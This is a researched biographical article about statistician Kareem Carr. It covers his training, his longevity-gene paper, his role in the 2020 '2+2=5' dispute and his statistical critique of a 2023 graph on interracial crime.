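# Kareem Carr: Statistician and Public Commentator on Data and AI

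## What training and research does Kareem Carr have?

Kareem Carr is a statistician with a Harvard doctorate in biostatistics who writes about data for the general public, mostly on Twitter (now X) as @kareem_carr. He became widely known in 2020, when his posts on the statement "2 + 2 = 5" set off a public dispute. Much of his public writing takes the form of threads, series of linked posts meant to be read as a single piece. In *Show and tell*, a short item he wrote for his school as a doctoral student, Carr said he had 160,000 followers and mentioned a guest appearance on MSNBC host Chris Hayes's podcast and a profile in Popular Mechanics.

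### From physics to biostatistics

Carr grew up in Saint Kitts and Nevis and moved to the United States for college. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Fighting misinformation one tweet at a time* (2023), he majored in physics at Illinois State and then earned a master's degree in mathematics at New York University. He went on to the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American organization that supports and publishes economic research. At Harvard he held two fellowships, one at an institute for quantitative social science and the other in the Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology. He also worked as a computational biologist at the Broad Institute, a biomedical and genomic research center run by Harvard and MIT. The profile doesn't include dates for these posts or details of his work in them.

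A computational biologist studies living things with programs and large data files, often alongside colleagues who work in a laboratory. At a genomics center, the data might be a list of the mutations in a tumor, or counts of how active each gene is in a tissue sample. A biostatistician uses and develops statistical methods for biology, medicine and public health. The two jobs overlap, and many people do both, but biostatisticians are distinguished by their concern with whether a pattern in the data could have come from chance or from the way the data was collected.

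The doctoral theses listed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dissertations* give an idea of the range of research in Carr's department. Anuraag Gopaluni worked on detecting disease outbreaks in real time, Stephanie Wu on dietary surveys, and Lara Maleyeff on trials that assign a treatment to whole groups of people. Jeffrey Miller, a professor in the department who later wrote a paper with Carr, works closer to computational biology. On his faculty page, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Jeffrey Miller*, he describes using genomic data to build mathematical models of the processes behind aging and cancer.

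Carr told the school that the doctoral program was "intense and demanding". The classes he singled out included Linda Kaboolian's course on negotiation and one taught by Professor Lee-Jen Wei. Wei taught that statisticians are often absent from the main conversations in public life, and Carr gave this as a reason for running his Twitter account.

### The genomics of the daily clock

His doctoral research concerned the genomics of the circadian rhythm. A University of Chicago dissertation, *Improved Statistical Methods for Analyzing Circadian Rhythms in High-Throughput Data* (2016), defines circadian rhythms as 24-hour physiological cycles that are driven by light and temperature but continue without them. They occur in every kingdom of life. Medical researchers care about them because disrupted rhythms both cause and result from many neurological and metabolic diseases.

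Carr's profile has only the topic of his thesis, with no method or finding, but the basic statistical problem in this field is easy to set out. Researchers take tissue samples around the clock and measure the activity of thousands of genes in each one. They then want to know which genes rise and fall with the time of day. To find out, they need a statistical model, meaning a mathematical description of how data arise, including the part due to chance. A common one for a single gene is

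y(t) = M + A cos(2π(t − φ)/24) + ε

Here y(t) is the gene's measured activity at hour t, M is its average level, A is the height of its daily swing, and φ is the hour when it peaks. The last term, ε, covers all other variation, such as differences between animals and measurement error. If A is zero, the gene has no daily rhythm. A researcher estimates A from the samples and asks how often noise alone would produce a swing that large.

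Testing one gene for a rhythm is routine, but testing thousands produces false positives. If a researcher tests 20,000 genes that have no rhythm and accepts any result that noise would produce less than 5% of the time, about 1,000 genes will still pass. Comparing two conditions, such as healthy and diseased tissue, adds another difficulty because the researcher must decide whether the rhythm itself has changed or only the gene's average level. Anyone working on circadian genomics has to deal with both problems, whatever method Carr used.

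### A paper on genes and lifespan

In *Identifying longevity associated genes by integrating gene expression and curated annotations*, Townes, Carr and Miller (2020) tried to predict which genes lengthen life and which shorten it in baker's yeast and the nematode worm *C. elegans*, both widely used in aging research. A gene is "pro-longevity" if more activity lengthens life or less activity shortens it, and "anti-longevity" if the reverse is true. Biologists can determine a gene's effect by altering it and measuring how long the organisms live, but this is slow and expensive. Computer predictions could help them choose which genes to test first.

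The three authors took their known answers from GenAge, a database of experimental findings on aging genes. After cleaning the data, they had 368 yeast genes and 703 worm genes. Some of the features they used to describe each gene came from the Gene Ontology, a standard set of labels for what a gene does and where in the cell it acts. Others were measurements of the gene's activity under hundreds or thousands of experimental conditions. Biologists usually treat each experiment as one observation and the genes as its measurements. Townes and colleagues instead treated each gene as an observation and the experiments as its measurements, which let them use experiments unrelated to aging.

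They compared five machine learning algorithms, methods that learn a rule from examples with known answers. The one they ended up preferring was a form of logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a probability p that the gene is pro-longevity:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the gene, and each β is that feature's weight. With a few hundred genes and more than 4,000 features, ordinary logistic regression is unreliable because that many weights can fit any set of answers perfectly, including chance patterns. The study therefore used a version with an "elastic net" penalty on large weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero and spreads weight across correlated features.

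Of the 368 yeast genes, 322 were anti-longevity, so a program that always answered "anti-longevity" would be right seven times in eight without learning anything. Townes and colleagues therefore scored each algorithm by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the algorithm ranks a randomly chosen pro-longevity gene above a randomly chosen anti-longevity gene. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They split the genes into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. With two species, five algorithms and five sets of features, this gave 250 scores. Most earlier studies had not reported results on genes held back from training, which makes a method look better than it is.

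The elastic net and the support vector machine consistently beat the other three methods. The two performed similarly, and the support vector machine did slightly better on the worm data alone. Gene Ontology labels were better predictors than activity measurements, and combining them tended to improve predictions further.

The researchers then trained the elastic net on all the GenAge genes and used it to score genes that GenAge did not cover. Among the worm genes it rated most likely to be pro-longevity were two from the hsp70 family, which help cells cope with heat and other stress. Earlier experiments had found that worms with extra copies of hsp70 live longer. The anti-longevity list included several genes for parts of the ribosome, the cell's protein factory, and experiments had shown that reducing the activity of such genes lengthens life. Other predictions conflicted with earlier evidence.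 For example, the model gave the yeast gene COX9 a 0.999 probability of being anti-longevity, but an earlier experiment had suggested the opposite.

Townes and colleagues called the agreement with the literature "remarkably good". But this is a fairly weak test, because they knew what the model had predicted when they searched for support, and for several genes they accepted indirect evidence, such as a gene being more active in long-lived worms. They did not report how often a similar search would find support for randomly chosen genes.

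The model did less well on a harder test, which used data from another research group that had deleted 4,698 yeast genes one at a time and measured how long the cells lasted. If the model's predictions were right, deleting the genes it rated as pro-longevity should have shortened life. For genes outside GenAge, the authors found an "extremely slight but not convincing downward trend" and said that this did not validate the model. They suggested that either the deletion data or GenAge may be unreliable, because the two often disagreed even about genes that appear in both. They also suggested that a cell that has completely lost a gene may switch on others to compensate, which would hide the gene's normal effect. They recommended that future experiments reduce the activity of genes instead of deleting them.

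Their discussion of limits shows how such a model can go wrong. In a version of the yeast model that used only Gene Ontology labels, the label "replicative cell aging" multiplied a gene's odds of being pro-longevity by 5.8. Two genes with that label, SIR2 and DNL4, ranked highest. Experiments support the prediction for SIR2. But DNL4 repairs DNA by a route that apparently has no effect on this kind of aging in yeast, so the label was a poor guide, and the model had no information to correct for this. The predictions are less firm than the comparison of algorithms and are best read as candidates for laboratory testing, which is how the researchers presented them.

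It is hard to say how much of this work was Carr's. He is the second of three authors, and in this field the first author usually does most of the analysis and the last usually supervises it. F. William Townes, the first author, had finished a Harvard thesis titled *Methods for Single Cell and Longevity Genomics* in 2019, so the project very probably grew out of his doctorate. Miller, the last author, lists grants for aging research from 2017 onward and a place on Townes's thesis committee in his curriculum vitae (Miller, 2025). Carr contributed to a project that the other two had good reason to lead.

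### The doctorate and his present work

Carr completed his PhD sometime between October 2023 and August 2025. In October 2023, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called him a PhD candidate and expected him to graduate that fall. He hoped to write a book about uncertainty after graduating. By August 2025, when he restarted his newsletter *Vital Statistics*, he was signing his name "Kareem Carr, PhD".

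The title of Carr's thesis and the name of his supervisor remain unclear. The department's list of dissertations does not include him under 2023, 2024 or 2025, but the list is incomplete. It also omits Sean McGrath, whose curriculum vitae lists a Harvard PhD in biostatistics from 2024, so Carr's absence is no evidence against his own Harvard doctorate. Miller does not include Carr among the doctoral students he advised or those on whose committees he sat.

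His present employer, if he has one, is also unclear. The author biography in Reletter's directory entry for his newsletter, *Vital Statistics*, lists a Harvard PhD and more than 170,000 Twitter followers. It also lists experience in statistical consulting, data science workshops and the computational biology of cancer, without dates or institutions. He may have done the cancer work during his time at the Broad Institute, where cancer genomics is a major field, but the biography does not connect the two.

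### What the training covers

Of the subjects Carr later argued about in public, misleading charts and careless claims about causes are closest to this background. Biostatisticians spend much of their time asking whether two groups differ because of the thing under study or because of something else, such as age or income, and the same reasoning applies to a graph about crime or a pandemic. On those subjects, his claims about how to read the data deserve more weight than any claims about what causes crime or disease, because his background does not make him a criminologist or an epidemiologist.

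Carr's training covers part of the dispute over 2 + 2 = 5. His master's degree covers the mathematics, and physics and statistics both teach people to ask what a number measures. But philosophers of mathematics study what numbers are and in what sense statements about them are true, and he has no listed degree or post in philosophy.

Carr has some training in artificial intelligence, but it is incomplete. The 2020 paper is a work of machine learning, and its main concerns (testing on data held back from training, unbalanced examples and misleading labels) apply to AI systems of every kind. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and underlie products such as ChatGPT, are a different technology from a logistic regression on a few hundred genes. None of his listed degrees or posts involved building a large language model.

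## What did Carr argue about 2 + 2 = 5, and was he right?

Carr joined an argument about mathematics and culture that had been running on Twitter for most of July 2020. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, an authoritarian party makes people believe that two and two make five, and this political association helps explain why remarks about arithmetic made so many people angry.

### How the dispute unfolded

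The dispute began on June 8, 2020, when James Lindsay, a writer with a doctorate in mathematics and a critic of left-wing academic theory, posted a mock dictionary entry defining 2 + 2 = 4 as "A perspective in white, Western mathematics that marginalizes other possible values." Lindsay described what followed in an essay published on August 3, which The Aquila Report partially reprinted as *2+2 Never Equals 5*. On July 5, someone sent the entry to the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones, who mocked it. Brittany Marshall, a teacher and doctoral student, then wrote that "the idea of 2+2 equaling 4 is cultural" and that Western imperialism had made people think of it as "the only way of knowing". On July 10, Shraddha Shirude, a mathematics teacher in Washington state, complained that critics had accused her ethnic studies program of claiming that 2 + 2 = 5, and asked how to "turn this into a true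 statement".

Lindsay was a party to the dispute, but his quotation of Marshall is reliable. The mathematician Keith Devlin, who sided with Marshall, quotes her post in nearly the same words in *Of Course, 2 + 2 = 4 is Cultural* (2020).

In his first post, on July 30, Carr wrote that the correct response to someone who says "2 + 2 = 5" is "What are your definitions and axioms?" and not "a rant about the decline of Western civilization", according to Know Your Meme's *2 + 2 = 5*. Lindsay posted a screenshot of it the same day and called it Orwellian. Carr replied with an example about rounding, and Lindsay set that post beside a picture of a collapsed bridge.

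On August 1, Carr, who has a master's degree in mathematics, posted a longer thread "as a former mathematician". Two days later Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medal winner, posted a thread that Know Your Meme describes as similar.

The most notorious posts came after Carr's. On August 3, Laurie Rubel, a professor of mathematics education at Brooklyn College, called it a "MYTH" that mathematics is "culturally neutral or in any way objective". The next day she wrote that the "of course math is neutral because 2+2=4" trope "reeks of white supremacist patriarchy". The Washington Examiner (2020) reported that she had said this of the equation itself, but the posts it reprinted show that she was describing the trope. Some people later assumed that Carr had set out to defend Rubel's remarks, but he posted on July 30, before she made them, though Marshall's post was already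 well known by then.

By the end of August, the American science and technology magazine Popular Mechanics had covered Carr's thread under the headline "Why Some People Think 2+2=5…and why they're right". Harvard's public health school promoted the article on Twitter on August 30. Some later accounts date the thread to 2021, but Carr posted it in the summer of 2020.

In these posts, Carr argued that the meaning of mathematical symbols depends on how they are defined, that applying numbers to the world involves choices that can go wrong, and that it is reasonable to ask whether mathematics is as objective as its creators intended. His critics often responded to one of these claims by attacking another.

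### Definitions and axioms

Carr's post of July 30 does not assert that 2 + 2 = 5. It recommends a question, and for ordinary whole numbers the question has a precise answer. The usual axioms, named after the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, start with 0 and an operation S that gives the next number. So 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), 3 is S(2), 4 is S(3) and 5 is S(4). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). From these,

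2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

Under the axioms, different numbers also have different successors and 0 is not the successor of any number, so 4 cannot equal 5. Anyone who gets 5 must have changed the meaning of a symbol or one of the rules, and Carr's question is a good way to find out which.

Mathematicians do change the rules, and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2021) defended Carr on this ground in *2+2 doesn't always equal 4*. Her main mathematical example is arithmetic modulo 3, which uses only the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Adding two of them gives the remainder left when their ordinary sum is divided by 3. Dividing 4 by 3 leaves 1, so 2 + 2 = 1. Clocks work the same way with 12, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock.

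This shows that "+" can have more than one meaning, but it doesn't produce a 5. Two whole numbers are equal modulo n when their difference is a multiple of n. For 2 + 2 to equal 5, n would have to divide 5 − 4 = 1, and the only positive whole number that does is 1. Modulo 1, all whole numbers are equal, so 2 + 2 equals 5 but also every other whole number. Modulo 3, 2 + 2 = 4 is still true, and so is 2 + 2 = 1, because 4 and 1 differ by 3.

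Other people tried changing the number base, but that only changes how four is written. Ricochet's *The Battle over '2+2=4' Started as a Joke*, which summarizes an article by the journalist Cathy Young, gives the examples of base 3, where 2 + 2 is written 11, and base 4, where it is written 10.

The obvious objection is that redefining a symbol doesn't change the original fact. If everyone swapped the meanings of "4" and "5", "2 + 2 = 5" would be true, but two apples and two more would still make the same number of apples. The social psychologist Lee Jussim makes this point in *2+2=5?*, an essay he updated in August 2026, by joking that if he defines "faster than light travel" as sipping coffee, then he is traveling faster than light.

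An anonymous Twitter account called Wokal Distance considered the argument about 2 + 2 = 5 dangerous as well as trivial. In a thread that The College Fix reported in August 2020, the account argued that people who say 2 + 2 can sometimes equal 5 want to unsettle the meaning of 2 + 2 = 4, not refute it, and that once meanings are loose, people can reach any conclusion they like. That would be a fair complaint about someone who refused to say what they meant by "2" or "+". It doesn't fit Carr's first post well, because he tells people there to ask for definitions, which makes loose meanings more precise.

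So Carr was right about definitions, but the point is elementary and gives nobody a reason to doubt 2 + 2 = 4.

### Applying numbers to the world

Carr's August 1 thread was mostly about how mathematical statements relate to reality. He began by calling statements like 2 + 2 = 4 "abstractions", meaning simplified stand-ins that keep some features of things and drop others. The blog post *New New Math* (2020) quotes his advice: "You should always think of these statements as associated with an underlying reality."

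Splice Today's *Two Plus Two is On My Mind* (2020) quotes Carr on people who put a rooster and a hen together and find three birds a year later, or who leave a fox with a hen and find only one animal. Someone might describe these cases as 1 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 1 = 1, and Carr said that such a person was making "a tremendously deep point". He wrote that he would always ask for more details before dismissing anyone as an idiot, "because maybe they're talking about chickens".

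Carr also made the argument in statistical terms, in a dense sentence that Splice Today mocked as an attempt to impress undergraduates. The sentence lists reasons why 2 + 2 = 4 might seem to fail in practice, all of them real problems in data analysis. "Definitional ambiguity" means that people may disagree about what counts as one item. "Measurement uncertainty" is error in reading an instrument, and "ambient stochasticity" is chance variation in the things being measured. "Exchangeability assumptions" treat different items as interchangeable. "The limits of causal intervention" is the hardest to interpret, but it presumably covers cases like the fox and the hen, where putting things together changes them.

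The rounding example that Lindsay had mocked is Carr's best because it can be worked out exactly. Carr asked readers to imagine a system that can't record fine differences, so that a reading of 2 could stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.4. (He said the system measured "to 1 decimal place", but he evidently meant the nearest whole number.) The system would record two quantities of 2.4 as 2 each, but their total, 4.8, as 5. Carr wrote that in such a system "this would look like 2+2=5".

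How often would this happen? Suppose that each true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, and that the two values are independent. Their sum then lies between 3 and 5. Sums near 4 are the most likely, because many pairs of values produce them, and sums near 3 or 5 are the least likely. A graph of the probabilities is a triangle with its peak at 4 and a height of 1. The sum rounds to 5 when it is at least 4.5, and the part of the triangle above 4.5 is a smaller triangle with a base of ½ and a height of ½:

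P(sum rounds to 5) = ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

By symmetry, the sum rounds to 3 one time in eight, and to 4 three times in four. Rounding first becomes less reliable as more quantities are added. If ten quantities each round to 2, their true total rounds to 20 only about 41% of the time. This is why people who work with data are taught to keep the extra digits during a calculation and round at the end.

The Federalist's *When Educrats Can't Even Agree That 2+2=4, Public Education Is A Joke* (2020) correctly objected that mathematics already has notation for errors and approximations, and that it isn't the equals sign. Rounding 2.4 and 2.4 and then adding gives 4, while adding first and then rounding gives 5. These are different calculations, and both results follow from ordinary arithmetic. But Carr said the result "would look like" 2 + 2 = 5, which is accurate. Lindsay's picture of the bridge also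 weakens his own argument, since an engineer who joins two beams needs to know how far their true lengths might differ from the recorded ones.

Carr's second example was weaker. He imagined measuring the distance between airports by the cost of a flight. Flights from A to B and from B to C cost $200 each, but a direct flight from A to C costs $500. The Federalist replied that this confuses prices with distances, but the example is about that confusion. A direct route can never be longer than a route with a stop, though it can cost more, so anyone who treats fares as distances will make mistakes. Still, $200 plus $200 is $400, so a traveler can save $100 by buying the two cheaper tickets.

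Hossenfelder offered better cases from physics. Pouring together two equal glasses of water at 20 degrees gives water at 20 degrees, not 40, because temperature reflects an average and averages don't add up the way apples do. Velocities don't simply add either. Einstein's rule for combining velocities u and v is

w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If u and v both equal c, the result is 2c/2, which is c again. Measured in units of the speed of light, Hossenfelder said, 1 + 1 is 1. But the formula gets this result by using ordinary addition, with 1 + 1 = 2 on both the top and the bottom. Physicists replaced the rule for combining velocities and left arithmetic as it was.

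The examples in Popular Mechanics have the same structure. In *So you think you know 2+2?*, a version of the article for the magazine's South African edition, Caroline Delbert (2022) asks how to interpret a reaction in which two cups of vinegar and two cups of baking soda produce five cups of fizz. She also considers a screw that points the same way after five full turns as after four but sits deeper in the wood.

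Carr's critics had a good answer. Unbound's *No Harvard, 2+2 Does Not Equal 5* pointed out that the arithmetic never fails, because the farmer with a new chick should write 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Jussim went further and accused Carr and his supporters of hiding a change in the meaning of "+". He wrote that nobody announces that "+" now means "two animals have sex", because the absurdity would then be plain. The true statement that animals reproduce, he argued, distracts readers from the switch. He borrowed the term "truth tracking bullshit" from a 2024 paper by the philosopher Florian Cova, for claims that appear to contribute to an inquiry but that a minimally competent inquirer would see through.

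Jussim is right about the switch. In the rooster example, "+" means "leave together for a year", which arithmetic doesn't describe. But people often make this kind of switch by accident, and then it isn't absurd. Suppose two clinics each report two patients with a rare disease, and one patient has visited both. An official who adds the reports gets four patients, but there are only three. The official has used "+" to mean "merge these lists", which is a different operation from addition when the lists overlap. Carr's habit of asking for details would catch the mistake.

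Carr drew a practical conclusion from his thread. Unbound quotes him as warning that when researchers create a score for something like intelligence or aggression, the "properties of this score might not mirror the real things being measured." For example, someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Unbound called this "a great point" and complained only that it had nothing to do with basic arithmetic.

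That seems to me the fair verdict on the applied claim, with one qualification.

Carr was right that numbers can mislead people who forget what the numbers stand for, and the rounding and clinic cases show that this has little to do with wordplay. But he was wrong to present these cases as exceptions to 2 + 2 = 4, because in each one someone has chosen the wrong sum.

### Whether mathematics is objective

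Carr's third claim is the most political, and retellings often exaggerate it. In a post quoted by the Washington Examiner, he wrote that some groups had, as a matter of objective fact, been more involved than others in creating modern mathematics. They may have been trying to make it objective, he continued, but "it's not stupid to ask if they actually succeeded!" Rubel had called the objectivity of mathematics a myth, but Carr left it as an open question. Campus Reform's *Harvard Public Health promotes article questioning if 2 plus 2 equals 4* quotes the same post and describes him as casting doubt on the objective nature of math, which is about the strongest reading his words support.

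Whether the question is a good one depends on what "objective" means. Devlin argued that people talk past each other because they confuse the universal truth of mathematical ideas with the cultural basis of those ideas. He had no doubt that two objects in one hand and two in the other make four. But people decide which axioms to adopt, which problems deserve funding and who can join the profession, and those decisions have a history. He also rejected the idea that arithmetic is Western. Galileo built on mathematics that Fibonacci had brought to Europe. Fibonacci had drawn on al-Khwarizmi in Baghdad, who had drawn on Brahmagupta in India.

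Devlin was mistaken when he wrote that the decisions behind accepted results such as 0.999… = 1 lead irrevocably to 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12, which he finds impossible to believe. Under the standard definition of an infinite sum, this series has no finite sum because its running totals (1, 3, 6, 10, …) grow without limit. The value −1/12 appears only when mathematicians extend the meaning of "sum" to series like this one. Devlin's example therefore supports Carr's point about definitions better than his own point about culture.

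A commenter under Hossenfelder's transcript challenged Carr's question on the grounds that he had not named a single mathematical result that was wrong because of who discovered it. Another commenter had brought up banks whose lending algorithms discriminate against black applicants, and the first replied that the fault lies in the model the algorithm uses, not in the mathematics. This distinction is sensible, and it makes the lending case an example of the kind of problem Carr warned about when numbers are applied to the world.

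Lindsay thought the question was part of a political program. He wrote that activists first present 2 + 2 = 4 as one truth among many, then deny that anyone can call it objectively true, and finally give people who claim to be oppressed the authority to decide. He called this "deconstruction", a term from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. But he also wrote that Marshall's view was "significantly different" from the one mathematicians were defending, and he suspected the mathematicians of helping the activists without realizing it. The posts that Carr's critics quote don't contain the last step of Lindsay's program, so Carr can at most be accused of helping unwittingly. Lindsay offered no evidence that the rounding and chicken examples had helped anyone politically.

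It is reasonable, then, to ask whether mathematics is objective, and philosophers have done so for centuries. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 is objective in the sense that matters most, because anyone who accepts the axioms can check the proof, whoever wrote it, and Carr gave no reason to think otherwise.

### What the episode did for his audience

Carr's rounding post had 7 retweets and comments and 14 likes in the screenshot that Lindsay used. Replies like this one usually reach fewer people than other posts, but these are small numbers for someone who would later have well over 100,000 followers. Within a month, several conservative outlets had published hostile articles about him, and a national magazine had published a friendly one. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the affair a "productive Twitter dialogue" and passed on Carr's hope that readers would come to see the "flexible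 relationship" between mathematical systems and people's perceptions of the world.

Jussim puts Carr's following at more than 150,000 and guesses that "half or more" came from this episode. He gives no count from before July 2020, and Carr kept posting about statistics for years afterward, so the share could be much lower.

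## How does Carr teach statistics and challenge misleading data?

After the dispute over 2 + 2 = 5, Carr kept using Twitter to teach statistics and criticize misleading charts. In his item for Harvard's public health school, he said he wanted to show that statisticians "can weigh in on more than specific technical details", because they know how to connect abstract numbers to reality. He had 160,000 followers when he wrote that, and by late 2025 he had more than 170,000, according to Reletter.

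In October 2023, Carr told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that many people assume there can be no bias in gathering data, and that bigotry "gets laundered" this way. He writes for people who recognize a graphic as racist but can't explain what is wrong with it, and he tries to give them "arguments they can use." This is hard to do, because the arguments have to hold up when the other side replies.

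### Lessons on bias, probability and uncertainty

In one of his teaching threads, Carr separates three problems that people call "bias". *Statistics and Bad Epistemology* (2021), a critical post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, reproduces the thread.

Data selection bias arises when some people are more likely than others to end up in the data. Carr's remedy is "an accurate mathematical model of the data creation process". Suppose half of a town's residents are young, and last year thieves robbed 10% of the young and 2% of the rest. The true robbery rate is 6%. If 40% of the young and 80% of the others answer a survey, the young supply a third of the answers, and the survey gives 4.7%. A statistician who knows the response rates can count each young person's answer twice, which brings the estimate back to 6%. This correction works only if the young people who answered were robbed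 at the same rate as those who didn't.

Statistical bias is a fault in the calculation. The tallest person in a sample of 50 is almost always shorter than the tallest person in the country, so anyone who uses the sample's maximum height to estimate the country's will guess too low. Bias due to generalization comes from applying a result to a different population, as when a hospital adopts a risk score developed on patients much younger than its own. Carr's remedy for this is to model both populations accurately.

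The blogger objected, correctly, that people also need explanations of how their measurements work. But nobody could build the models Carr asks for without such explanations, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

Carr's newsletter, *Vital Statistics*, covers more basic ground. In "How I Learned to Think Like a Statistician" (August 2025), he recalls that in high school statistics seemed "a jumble of bizarre formulas that defied explanation", and he describes three lessons he says he learned from life rather than in class. In another post that month, he says the hardest part of learning statistics isn't the math. The newsletter's audience is small compared with that of his threads, some of which millions of people have viewed. Its ten posts from August to October 2025 drew between 32 and 153 likes each.

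In October 2025, Carr wrote about the "ferocious debate" between the two schools of statistics, the frequentists and the Bayesians. Quillette's *The Great Statistical Schism* (2015) explains that they disagree about what probability is. A coin that lands heads eight times in ten can show the difference.

For a frequentist, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions. Ten flips of a fair coin can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 56 of them have eight or more heads:

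(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

So the result is fairly surprising if the coin is fair. But a frequentist won't give a probability that this particular coin is fair, because it either is or isn't, however many times anyone flips it.

For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, so the question has an answer, though the answer depends on what one believed beforehand. Say the coin came from a box where nine coins in ten are fair and the rest are trick coins that land heads 80% of the time. The chance of exactly eight heads is 0.044 with a fair coin and 0.302 with a trick coin. The probability that this is a trick coin is then

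(0.1 × 0.302) / (0.1 × 0.302 + 0.9 × 0.044) ≈ 43%

If half the coins in the box were trick coins, the answer would be 87%. Frequentists distrust a method in which the starting belief matters so much. Bayesians reply that people want to know whether the coin is fair, which the frequentist calculation doesn't show. Quillette takes the Bayesian side and argues that the dominance of frequentists has worsened science's problems with irreproducible results.

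The book Carr was planning in 2023 was also going to be about uncertainty, which he considers central to people's lives. He told Harvard's public health school that people either ignore it or treat it as a defect, and he wanted to give readers a framework for making decisions under uncertainty.

### The graph of race and violent crime

In May 2023, Jordan Neely, a black man, died on the New York subway after a white passenger put him in a chokehold. Some people on the right complained about the amount of press coverage, and a Twitter account called End Wokeness posted a cartoon of a television camera pointed at a short bar on a graph. The bar represented about 60,000 violent incidents in 2018 with a white offender and a black victim. A much taller bar in the background represented about 550,000 with a black offender and a white victim.

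Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, replied by asking why the media would "misrepresent the real situation to such an extreme degree", Mother Jones' *Did Elon Musk Unleash Racist Dog Whistles to Woo Tucker Carlson?* (2023) reported. Musk had 138 million followers, and the post received more than 16 million views, according to Popular Information's *Elon Musk's obsession with anti-white bias*.

Carr answered with two threads. The first, on May 6, was mainly about causes. He wanted numbers to help him understand "why things are happening and what I can do about it", and a graph with race as its only variable couldn't do that. He asked whether black-on-white crime came mainly from hatred of white people or from the fact that black Americans are disproportionately poor, which he thought far more probable. In a technical thread on May 8, he added that the graph left out same-race crime, turned percentages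 into raw counts, and ignored differences in age and wealth.

He also rebuilt the graph from its source, a table in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2018* (2019). The figures come from a large government survey that asks people aged 12 or older about crimes against them. White victims described 3,581,360 violent incidents in which they could give the offender's race, and 15.3% of those offenders were black. Black victims described 563,940, and 10.6% of the offenders were white. Multiplying gives the two bars:

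3,581,360 × 15.3% ≈ 548,000
563,940 × 10.6% ≈ 60,000

The bars are therefore accurate, and the first is 9.2 times the second.

### Can group size explain the gap?

Carr preferred the original percentages. He pointed out that 15.3% is close to the black share of the population, which he gave as 14.6%, and said that the raw counts obscured this. His comparison makes the two shares look a little closer than they are. The survey's own population figure is 12.0%, and both it and the 15.3% exclude black people who are Hispanic or of more than one race.

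He then offered a "default hypothesis". Most Americans are white, so if offenders picked victims at random, most victims of black offenders would be white. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why one bar is taller than the other. Let w and b be the white and black shares of the population, and T the total number of incidents. If everyone is equally likely to be an offender and equally likely to be a victim, then

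black-on-white incidents = T × b × w
white-on-black incidents = T × w × b

These are the same number, whatever the sizes of the groups. The larger group has more potential offenders, but it also has more potential victims, and the two effects cancel.

Carr later denied this. After End Wokeness posted a new version of the chart, in which black people attacked white people at 42 times the rate of the reverse, Carr told a critic that "The null hypothesis isn't that they would be the same." Noah Carl, an editor at Aporia magazine, replied in *Interpreting interracial crime numbers* that this is the null hypothesis, and he is right on this point. But he also rejected the figure of 42. The chart's author had divided each count by the population of the offender's race. The white population is about five times the black population, so this inflates the original gap about fivefold.

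The survey's figures make it possible to see what does produce the gap:

| | Black-on-white | White-on-black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offending rates, random victims | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1 |
| Offending rates in the survey, random victims | 720,000 | 320,000 | 2.2 |
| Survey estimates for 2018 | 550,000 | 60,000 | 9.2 |

Part of it is a difference in offending rates. Victims described about 35 incidents with a black offender per 1,000 black people, and about 16 with a white offender per 1,000 white people. The larger part is a difference in who the victims were. White people were the victims in 47% of incidents with a black offender, below their 62% share of the population. Black people were the victims in 2% of incidents with a white offender, far below their 12% share.

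Carr had warned that the graph made it look as if black offenders were "going out of their way to seek out white victims". Black offenders attacked white people less often than random choice would predict. This is evidence against that reading but isn't conclusive, because Americans mix mostly with people of their own race and offenders don't choose from the whole population.

Segregation doesn't explain the gap either. As Carl notes, black people meet white people exactly as often as white people meet black people, so fewer meetings would shrink both bars in the same proportion. The gap must come from what happens at those meetings, or from which people are present. *Racial Stereotypes and Robbery* (O'Flaherty and Sethi, 2004) uses a model based on racial stereotypes to explain why white-on-black robberies are so rare. But most of the incidents in the graph are simple assaults, and the model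 may not apply to them.

### How Carr's other objections hold up

Carr is right that the graph hides same-race crime, but he overstated how much of it there is. He wrote that the vast majority of violent crimes have a white victim and a white offender. In the 2018 survey these were the largest group, at 2.2 million, but they made up about 42% of incidents where the victim could describe the offender's race. All same-race incidents together made up about three in five. For 2012–15, the same-race share was 51%, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Race and Hispanic Origin of Victims and Offenders, 2012-15*.

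On age, he cited figures showing that in 2018 the most common age was 58 among white Americans and 27 among black Americans, and said that the graph was "essentially comparing 58 year olds to 27 year olds". This exaggerates, since most people in a group aren't its most common age. Age does matter, because victims identified people aged 12 to 17 as offenders about twice as often per head as people aged 30 or older. Narrower age bands would explain more, but a twofold difference between these groups makes it unlikely that age accounts for most of a ninefold gap.

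The survey table has no information about offenders' wealth, so it can't be used to test that objection. A study described in Brookings' *Rethinking the role of race in crime and police violence* (2024) offers some support for it. The study found that, after adjustment for other factors, cities with a larger share of black residents didn't have more violent crime. But it compared cities, so it provides little evidence about who attacks whom.

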